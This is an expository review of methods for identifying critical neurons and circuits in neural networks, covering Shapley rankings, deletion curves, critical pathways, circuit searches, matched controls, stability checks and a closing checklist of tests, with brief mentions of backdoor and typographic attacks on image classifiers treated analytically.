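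Backdoors are a good test of what a repair shows about a neuron's role, because the origin of the fault is known. If removing 1% of the neurons stops the attack and barely affects accuracy, the attack depends on at least some of those neurons, and the network can still classify normal images without them. But they may not detect the trigger. Some may only pass on a signal from earlier layers or raise the target class's score. They may also have a normal function that other neurons can take over, especially after retraining. To test whether these neurons are enough to cause the attack, an experimenter could record their outputs on a triggered image and insert those outputs while the network processes a clean one. If the prediction changes to the target class, the outputs are enough to activate the backdoor.

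### Protecting neurons in continual learning

A network that learns several tasks in sequence often loses its ability to do the earlier ones. To prevent this, after each task Vahedifar and colleagues freeze the filters with the highest Shapley values (the top 10% for CIFAR-100 and the top 20% for ImageNet). Later tasks can still use the frozen filters.

The sets of filters selected for different tasks often overlapped. For two tasks, the number of shared filters divided by the number in at least one of the two sets was typically 0.3 to 0.5. For sets of equal size, 46% to 67% of the filters selected for one task were also selected for the other.

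Vahedifar and colleagues compared their method with NFL+, the best competing method that stores no old images. In the class-incremental test, the network must choose among all the classes it has learned so far. In the easier task-incremental test, it is given the task each image belongs to. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet after the last task.

| Number of tasks | Class-incremental, Shapley | Class-incremental, NFL+ | Task-incremental, Shapley | Task-incremental, NFL+ |
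|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.30% | 38.42% | 57.82% | 51.36% |
| 20 | 34.20% | 31.50% | 50.45% | 45.80% |
| 50 | 25.60% | 22.40% | 40.18% | 37.20% |

The figure of 41.30% is doubtful. The paper's table of computing costs gives 39.42% for the same test, and the paper's final accuracies for the ten individual tasks also average 39.4%. If 39.42% is correct, the lead over NFL+ would be 1.0 point instead of 2.9. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the lead is also 1.0 point (54.70% against 53.70%).

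The class-incremental results also contradict the claim that the method causes essentially no forgetting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 90.0% to 33.5% by the end. On ImageNet, the individual results imply that accuracy on the first nine tasks fell by an average of 32 points after the network had learned them, whereas the paper reports a loss of 0.05. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because the network must choose among ten times as many classes at the end. A frozen filter's input can also change as filters in earlier layers continue to learn. The paper reports no forgetting in the task-incremental test.

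Freezing clearly matters, because accuracy dropped sharply when Vahedifar and colleagues let just 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change. It is less clear how much the Shapley ranking contributes. They argue that comparing their method with WSN, which also protects part of the network, isolates the ranking's effect. With half the network available to each task, their method reached 79.76% on CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental test, compared with 64.00% for WSN. But WSN selects single weights instead of filters, so the ranking isn't the only difference. Freezing the same number of filters, chosen at random or by weight size, would test the ranking more directly.

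## Whether the selected neurons are the ones the model relies on

A classifier relies on a neuron if its predictions depend on the information about the image in the neuron's output. The usual evidence that a method has found such neurons is a large drop in the classifier's performance when they are removed, but the drop can have other causes. A small set of neurons can even reproduce a prediction without including the neurons that originally produced it.

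### What a deletion curve establishes

Ghorbani and Zou tested their ranking with a deletion curve, which plots accuracy against the number of filters removed in ranked order. The test removes filters the same way the scoring does, by replacing each filter's output with its mean, and it uses the same accuracy measure. A steep curve therefore mainly shows that the search found filters whose removal by this method lowers that measure.

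The curve does show that Inception-v3 can't classify without a certain set of 30 filters, however the experimenter chose them. In a network where switching on a neuron never lowers performance, if removing a set *R* breaks the network, then every set of neurons that can classify alone must include at least one member of *R*. If some set *S* outside *R* could classify alone, it would still be working after the removal of *R*, and the other remaining neurons would do no harm, so the network would still classify. It doesn't follow that every member of *R* is indispensable. Real networks also contain some harmful neurons, so they obey this rule only roughly.

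*R* may not be the only such set. The first two layers of Inception-v3 have 32 filters each, and removing either layer reduces accuracy to chance, so the network has at least two critical sets of 32 filters that don't overlap. An experimenter can look for more sets by keeping the 30 selected filters on and repeating the search among the others.

### Three interchangeable neurons

The highest-ranked neurons may not be the most damaging set to remove. Suppose a network with six neurons has a score of 1. Neurons A1, A2 and A3 are interchangeable, and any one of them is enough to provide 0.6 of the score. The other three contribute independently: B1 and B2 add 0.15 each, and B3 adds 0.1. The Shapley value divides the 0.6 equally, so each A neuron gets 0.2 and ranks above all the B neurons. Yet removing two A neurons leaves the score at 1, while removing B1 and B2 lowers it to 0.7.

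| Neurons removed | Loss in Shapley order | Loss in leave-one-out order | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing two A neurons causes no loss because the third is enough on its own, whereas removing B1 and B2 causes a loss of 0.3. With three removals, the Shapley order causes a larger loss, 0.6 against 0.4. Greedy removal gives the same losses as the leave-one-out order here, because removing an A neuron has no effect until the other two are gone.

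No ranking could produce the largest loss in every row, because the most damaging pair (B1 and B2) shares no neuron with the most damaging three (the A neurons). A single number for the whole curve doesn't show this. The average score left after one to six removals is 0.46 in the Shapley order and 0.56 in the leave-one-out order, so the Shapley order looks better overall even though it does no damage at first.

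Scoring pairs doesn't solve the problem. If a pair counts as a single player, A1 and A2 together get 0.3, because they add 0.6 if they come before A3 and nothing if they come after it. B1 and B2 also get 0.3, even though removing them hurts the intact network and removing A1 and A2 doesn't.

Sorting the sampled drops by how many neurons were still working would show more than their average does. Nagarajan and colleagues did this for distracting regions in natural images and found that a region's average contribution fell almost linearly as more of the image became visible. If the decline is exactly linear, the Shapley value is halfway between the first and last contributions. Sorting the drops for neurons would take no extra computation, because Neuron Shapley already measures each drop at a known point in the order.

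### Keeping only the selected neurons

The opposite test keeps the selected neurons and removes the rest. Inception-v3 fails after losing a random tenth of its filters, so the top 30 could hardly classify images with the other 17,186 fixed at their means. This doesn't contradict the finding that the network needs the top 30, because filters can be necessary without being enough on their own.

*Bigram Subnetworks* deals with this by defining a set as sufficient if adding it to some minimal subnetwork produces the behaviour. The paper also distinguishes sufficiency from faithfulness, which means reproducing the behaviour of the full model. If a classifier mistakes some zebras for horses, a set that recognises every zebra is sufficient for the task but not completely faithful to the classifier.

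In an image classifier, the background must at least pass information about the image through every layer. Bau and colleagues kept only 20 units in one layer for recognising ski resorts, and left all the other layers intact. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) kept all the lower layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, but only a tenth of the neurons in the upper layers, chosen for one class. The result is a smaller network that recognises only that class.

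Such a network also needs a test on the other classes, because a network for birds that accepted every picture would recognise 100% of the birds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so if the network accepted 98% of the bird pictures and 10% of the others, almost half of the pictures it accepted would not show birds.

### Critical pathways for single images

A sufficient set may be much smaller for one photograph than for a whole class. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, searched for such sets in VGG-16. They multiplied the output of each channel *k* by a number $\lambda_k$, called a gate, and adjusted the gates for each image to minimise

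$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i+\gamma\sum_k\lambda_k,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

where $p_i$ is the full network's probability for class *i* and $q_i$ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second pushes gates towards zero. All gates start at 1. After 30 steps, the method returns the gates with the lowest loss among those that left the top prediction unchanged. The channels whose gates remain above zero form the critical path.

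On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Top-one accuracy stayed at 70.8%, but the method guarantees this by keeping the full network whenever it finds no path with the same prediction. Top-five accuracy, which is better evidence, fell only from 90.0% to 88.5%.

Two simpler methods, which repeatedly discarded the smallest weights or the least active channels, had to keep about 89% of the network. But the comparison was uneven, because the simpler methods could only remove weights or channels and stopped as soon as the top prediction changed, while the gates could rise as high as 10, amplifying the remaining channels. The paths therefore show what 13.5% of the channels can do after the method has tuned them for one image, which may differ from what they did in the intact network.

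Wang, Su and colleagues also tested whether the full network needs these channels. For each image, they switched off the 1% of channels on the path with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels. That is about six channels if their count covers the 4,224 filters in the convolutional layers. VGG-16's top-one accuracy dropped by 33.8 points. Inception-v3 lost a similar 36 points without its ten highest-ranked filters, but Ghorbani and Zou removed the same ten for every image, whereas these six can change from one image to the next. The result therefore doesn't imply that VGG-16's overall accuracy depends on six particular channels.

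In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed how a path can preserve a prediction for the wrong reason. For example, a class score might be the sum of the outputs of two neurons, A and D. On a zebra photograph, A detects stripes and outputs 2. Neuron B outputs 3, and D computes max(0, 2 − B), so D outputs 0.

| | A | B | D | Class score |
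|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B set to zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When A and B are removed, nothing inhibits D, and its output exactly replaces the lost stripe signal. D alone therefore passes the test for a sufficient path. But D contributed nothing in the intact network, and its output now comes from a constant, so it would be the same for any image.

To see how many silent neurons a method could select, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm that repeatedly removes the least important active neurons and never removes silent ones. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been silent in the intact network. Because they designed the algorithm to fail in this way, the result shows that the criterion can be met by selecting mostly silent neurons, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary methods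 select them. For Wang, Su and colleagues' method, about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent. Its paths moved further from the originally active neurons when the gates started at random values instead of 1.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing a path's neurons by their contribution to the class score, using either the Taylor score or gradients added up as the neuron's output rises from zero. Both scores are zero for a silent neuron by definition, so the fact that these paths contain no silent neurons isn't evidence that they are right. In a more useful check, they generated a picture that maximised the class score while only the path was working. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced figs even with 98% of the neurons excluded, while most paths chosen only to preserve the output produced something like noise.

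Ignoring silent neurons makes sense if the replacement value is zero, because removing them then changes nothing, and Khakzar and colleagues prove that their Shapley value is zero. It doesn't suit mean removal. If a neuron is usually active, its silence can help rule out a class, and replacing it with its mean would hide that information, so its Shapley value for that image may be large.

### Class circuits in recent vision models

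Researchers often use "circuit" for a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers for circuits for single classes. Their circuits consist of connections instead of neurons. Each attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. A connection is one component's contribution to the input of another. A standard ViT-B has about 2,000 connections of the types the paper lists.

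For each photograph *x* of the target class, the method uses a second version $\tilde x$ in which an image-editing model has painted over the object with plausible background. If $r_u$ is the output of component *u* and *C* is the current circuit, component *v* receives

$$\sum_{(u\to v)\in C} r_u(x)\;+\sum_{(u\to v)\notin C} r_u(\tilde x)$$

The search starts with every connection in the circuit and tests each in turn. It removes a connection if replacing its value with the one from the edited image barely reduces the correct class's lead in score. Żukowska and colleagues then evaluate the finished circuit by its accuracy, because they require the final measure to differ from the one that guided the search. This partly avoids the problem with deletion curves, although both measures depend on the same class scores and the same kind of replacement. They report that a small fraction of the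 connections preserves the model's performance, and that the circuits are up to ten times sparser than those found by earlier methods.

The edited images limit what "sufficient" means here. An edited photograph still shows the background, so connections outside the circuit still supply information about it. Suppose a photograph shows an arm holding a dumbbell, and the editing model paints over only the dumbbell. An arm detector has almost the same output in both versions, so the search can drop its connections with little effect, even if the model can't recognise the dumbbell without the arm. Fixing those connections at their average values over many images would reveal the dependence.

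*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a related difference in language models. When the researchers replaced removed activations with values from other inputs, circuits achieved good scores more easily but were unsatisfying on inspection. Replacing the activations with their mean led to much more complete circuits. A circuit's score may therefore depend as much on the replacement values as on the circuit.

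Another limit is that all the images for a class circuit belong to that class, and the model must classify them correctly. High accuracy on these images can't by itself show that the circuit would reject images of other classes.

A sufficient circuit may also have substitutes elsewhere in the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) measured sufficiency and necessity separately for each class. The networks it studied were trained jointly by several computers, each using its own uneven share of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks still classified bags, ankle boots and dresses with substantial accuracy after the main circuits for those classes were removed. The paper attributes this to secondary pathways that also carry the class. These networks may be unusually redundant because of how they were trained, but the result is a good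 reason to test any circuit for both sufficiency and necessity.

### Matched controls

The 20 random filters that Inception-v3 could lose without harm are a weak control because Ghorbani and Zou drew them from the whole network, whereas the critical filters are concentrated in early layers. A random set of 20 includes fewer than one filter from the first five layers on average, and about 62% of such sets include none. The difference in harm may therefore reflect the fragility of early layers as well as the importance of the particular filters identified as critical.

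A better control draws its random filters from the same layers as the selected ones. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer for a similar reason. If four of the selected filters come from a layer of 32, each control set should include four of the other 28. Suppose removing layer-matched sets of ten filters lowered accuracy by 25 points on average. Of the 36 points lost by removing the top ten, 25 would then be typical for filters in those layers, and only 11 would depend on which filters the method chose.

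The control filters' outputs should also vary about as much as those of the selected filters. Under mean removal, a filter's standard deviation is the typical size of the disturbance caused by removing it. If the selected filters vary three times as much as the controls, the experiment compares large disturbances with small ones. But a filter may matter because its output varies a lot, and matching on standard deviation removes that part of its importance from the comparison. It is therefore best to report the layer-matched result both with and without this matching.

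One control set isn't enough, because some sets do much more damage than others. If the experimenter draws 999 matched sets and the selected set does more damage than all of them, a randomly chosen set would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same. Matching by layer becomes impossible when the selected set takes up most of a layer, because too few filters are left to draw from.

### Lost information or general damage

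Removing the selected filters may do more damage than removing matched controls because the later layers are especially sensitive to changes in the selected filters. Kousar and Zia address this for whole blocks by using disturbances with shuffled channels. For a single filter, the experimenter can also replace its output with its output on another photograph of the same class or on a photograph of a different class, and compare the effects.

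| Output inserted into the stripe filter for a zebra photograph | If the classifier uses the stripe signal | If the later layers are sensitive to any change |
|---|---|---|
| From another zebra photograph | Little damage | Damage |
| From a sofa photograph | Much more damage | Similar damage for a change of similar size |

The filter's output on a photograph of another zebra will usually be closer to the original output, so the experimenter should compare replacements that change the output by similar amounts. A channel also encodes where the stripes are, so using photographs with the animal in roughly the same place makes it less likely that a misplaced signal causes the damage.

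This is a simple form of causal scrubbing, a test that replaces a component's activity with its activity on other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, although they perform well under mean removal.

Testing a few replacement values can't rule out that another value would give a different answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore uses methods that can prove how a circuit behaves across a continuous range of replacement values and a whole region of input images. It also distinguishes several grades of minimality. A locally minimal circuit breaks if it loses any single component. A subset-minimal circuit has no smaller working circuit inside it, and a cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any working circuit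 in the network. The example in which losing any one of three components breaks the behaviour, but losing two of them does not, is only locally minimal. The paper tested its methods on standard models from research on verifying neural networks, which are usually far smaller than Inception-v3.

### Neurons with several roles

A neuron that the classifier uses can still be hard to describe, because it may respond to several unrelated patterns. Suppose one filter responds to zebra stripes and to the grilles of police vans. It will rank high for both classes, and removing it will reduce accuracy on both. Someone who studied only zebras would call it a stripe detector and miss its response to grilles.

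Żukowska and colleagues argue that connections can separate such roles. The experimenter could cut the filter's connection to a zebra detector and leave its connection to a van detector intact. But this separates the roles only by where the signal goes, not by which pattern caused it. If the zebra detector receives a high value, the connection doesn't show whether stripes or a grille produced it. Their own circuits also can't separate the roles of a single neuron, because they treat each attention head or feed-forward block as one component, and a feed-forward block in ViT-B has 3,072 hidden neurons.

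Conversely, one pattern can be spread over several neurons. Let *s* be the amount of stripes in a picture and *g* the amount of grass, both measured from their averages. Suppose one neuron outputs *s* + *g* and another outputs *s* − *g*, apart from a constant. A zebra detector in the next layer adds the two outputs to get 2*s*, and a meadow detector subtracts the second from the first to get 2*g*.

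| Removed | Signal to zebra detector | Signal to meadow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2*s* | 2*g* |
| First neuron | *s* − *g* | *g* − *s* |
| Second neuron | *s* + *g* | *s* + *g* |
| The direction that carries stripes | 0 | 2*g* |

Removing either neuron damages both detectors, so both neurons would appear on the lists for both classes. Neither list would reveal that the layer represents stripes and grass separately. To remove only the stripes, the experimenter has to remove a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. If **a** is the list of outputs, measured from their means, and **v** is a direction of length 1, the altered outputs are

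$$\mathbf a'=\mathbf a-(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v)\,\mathbf v$$

Here **v** = (1, 1)/√2, and the two neurons are left with *g* and −*g*.

Zhou and colleagues found that single units described a layer better than random mixtures of units did, but a direction found by training would be a stronger baseline. A short list of neurons for each class would probably be a poor description of a network trained to have little class selectivity, like those in *Selectivity considered harmful*.

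Żukowska and colleagues used a version of direction removal to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which text on an image makes the model predict the wrong class. For each component in the circuit that the attack uses, they compared its outputs on attacked and clean images and took the average difference as the direction **v**. While the model was classifying an image, they changed the component's output **h** at each patch to

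$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\max\!\left(0,\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2}\right)\mathbf v$$

where α sets the strength. The formula changes only outputs that point towards the attack. They report that this defended CLIP against the attacks, and that similar changes corrected mistakes between easily confused classes. The components stay switched on and can continue their other work, which is an advantage over removing neurons when a neuron serves several purposes. But a successful correction doesn't prove that the direction carries only the attack, since anything else that points the same way will also shrink.

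### Stability of the selection

A list of critical neurons is more convincing if another reasonable experiment produces nearly the same list. The list can vary with the removal method (zeroing and mean removal agree only weakly in GPT-2) and with the choice of images.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, note that adding or replacing a few images of a class can unpredictably change which neurons a method selects. They therefore repeat the selection many times, each time deleting every image with probability *p*. A neuron enters the final circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it and stays out if more than τ reject it. In all other cases, the method makes no decision about the neuron and leaves it out of the circuit. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions for the first two groups would survive any

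$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images, where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, for example, *r* is 5.

This is demanding because at *p* = 0.9 each run uses only about a tenth of the images. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters for a class on 25 images, which would leave two or three per run. One image would change recall by 33 to 50 percentage points, so few filters could pass. The method needs either many more images or a smoother score than recall.

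Anani and colleagues tested certified circuits on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, selecting neurons by scores such as activation and relevance. On images from sources not used for selection, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In one example, the circuit for African crocodiles kept a neuron for teeth but dropped one for birds, which appear in some crocodile photographs.

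A stable neuron may detect something that often appears with the object instead of the object itself. Arms appear in so many dumbbell photographs that an arm filter would probably pass the stability test. A bird neuron fails the test for crocodiles because only some crocodile photographs contain birds, but the classifier might still rely on it whenever one does. Stability helps describe what the class as a whole depends on, but it can miss neurons that matter for only some of its images.

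Selecting single neurons seems less stable than selecting larger components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) repeated a circuit search with five random seeds in two models of protein sequences and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits.

| Model | Attention heads kept, of those in any circuit | Neurons kept, of those in any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 149 of 180 (83%) | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) |
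| ESM-C | 102 of 124 (82%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The neurons that passed overlapped with those with the highest importance scores by 84% in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C, so much of the instability probably concerns neurons with lower scores. The percentages may be quite different for an image classifier, since ESM-3 and ESM-C are not vision models.

For Inception-v3, a simple check would be to rank the filters twice, on separate halves of the images, and compare the two top-100 lists. Unrelated lists would share 0.6 filters on average, so an overlap of 30 would be far above chance, but the other 70 filters on each list would still depend on which images the experimenter used. If the lists differ but removing either set of filters does equal damage on new images, the filters that differ may be interchangeable, like the A neurons above.

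Retraining the network is a harder test, because the filters of two separately trained networks don't correspond one to one. Filter 12 in one network may have the same function as filter 40 in another, or as several filters together. Researchers can instead compare how many neurons are critical, which layers contain them and what they respond to. Amjad and colleagues averaged their digit and clothing results over 50 networks with different random starts, so their conclusions are about kinds of neurons rather than individual ones. The layers that contain the critical neurons may also change if the training task does, as they did in the two almost identical transformers that Wang, Liu and colleagues compared.

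### A checklist of tests

Each test supports a different claim. All of them require separate images for selecting the neurons and for measuring the result.

| Test | Result needed to pass | What the experimenter can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the selected neurons | Performance collapses | With this kind of removal, the network can't do the task without this set. |
| Remove random sets matched by layer and activation size | Nearly all do less damage | These neurons matter more than comparable ones in the same layers. |
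| Keep the selected neurons on and search for another critical set | A thorough search finds none of similar size | There is no sign of another small set that matters as much. |
| Keep only the selected neurons on a stated background, and test other classes too | The target class remains recognisable and false positives stay rare | With this background, these neurons are enough. |
| Compare the kept neurons' outputs with those in the intact network | The outputs are similar | The smaller network probably reaches its answer in much the same way. |
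| Insert outputs from the same class and from other classes | Only outputs from other classes do much damage | The classifier uses information about the class that these neurons carry. |
| Measure recall and precision for every class | Only the target class suffers | Among the classes tested, the damage is specific to this one. |
| Show the suspected pattern with and without the object | The neurons' effect follows the pattern | The description of what they detect is probably right. |
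| Remove trained directions in the same layer | They separate the classes no better than the neurons do | Single neurons are a reasonable way to describe this layer. |
| Repeat the selection with other images, seeds and removal methods | Most of the same neurons return | The list doesn't depend heavily on these choices. |
| Repeat the whole study on newly trained networks | The number, layers and roles of the critical neurons are similar | The pattern is typical of this design and training, not of one network. |
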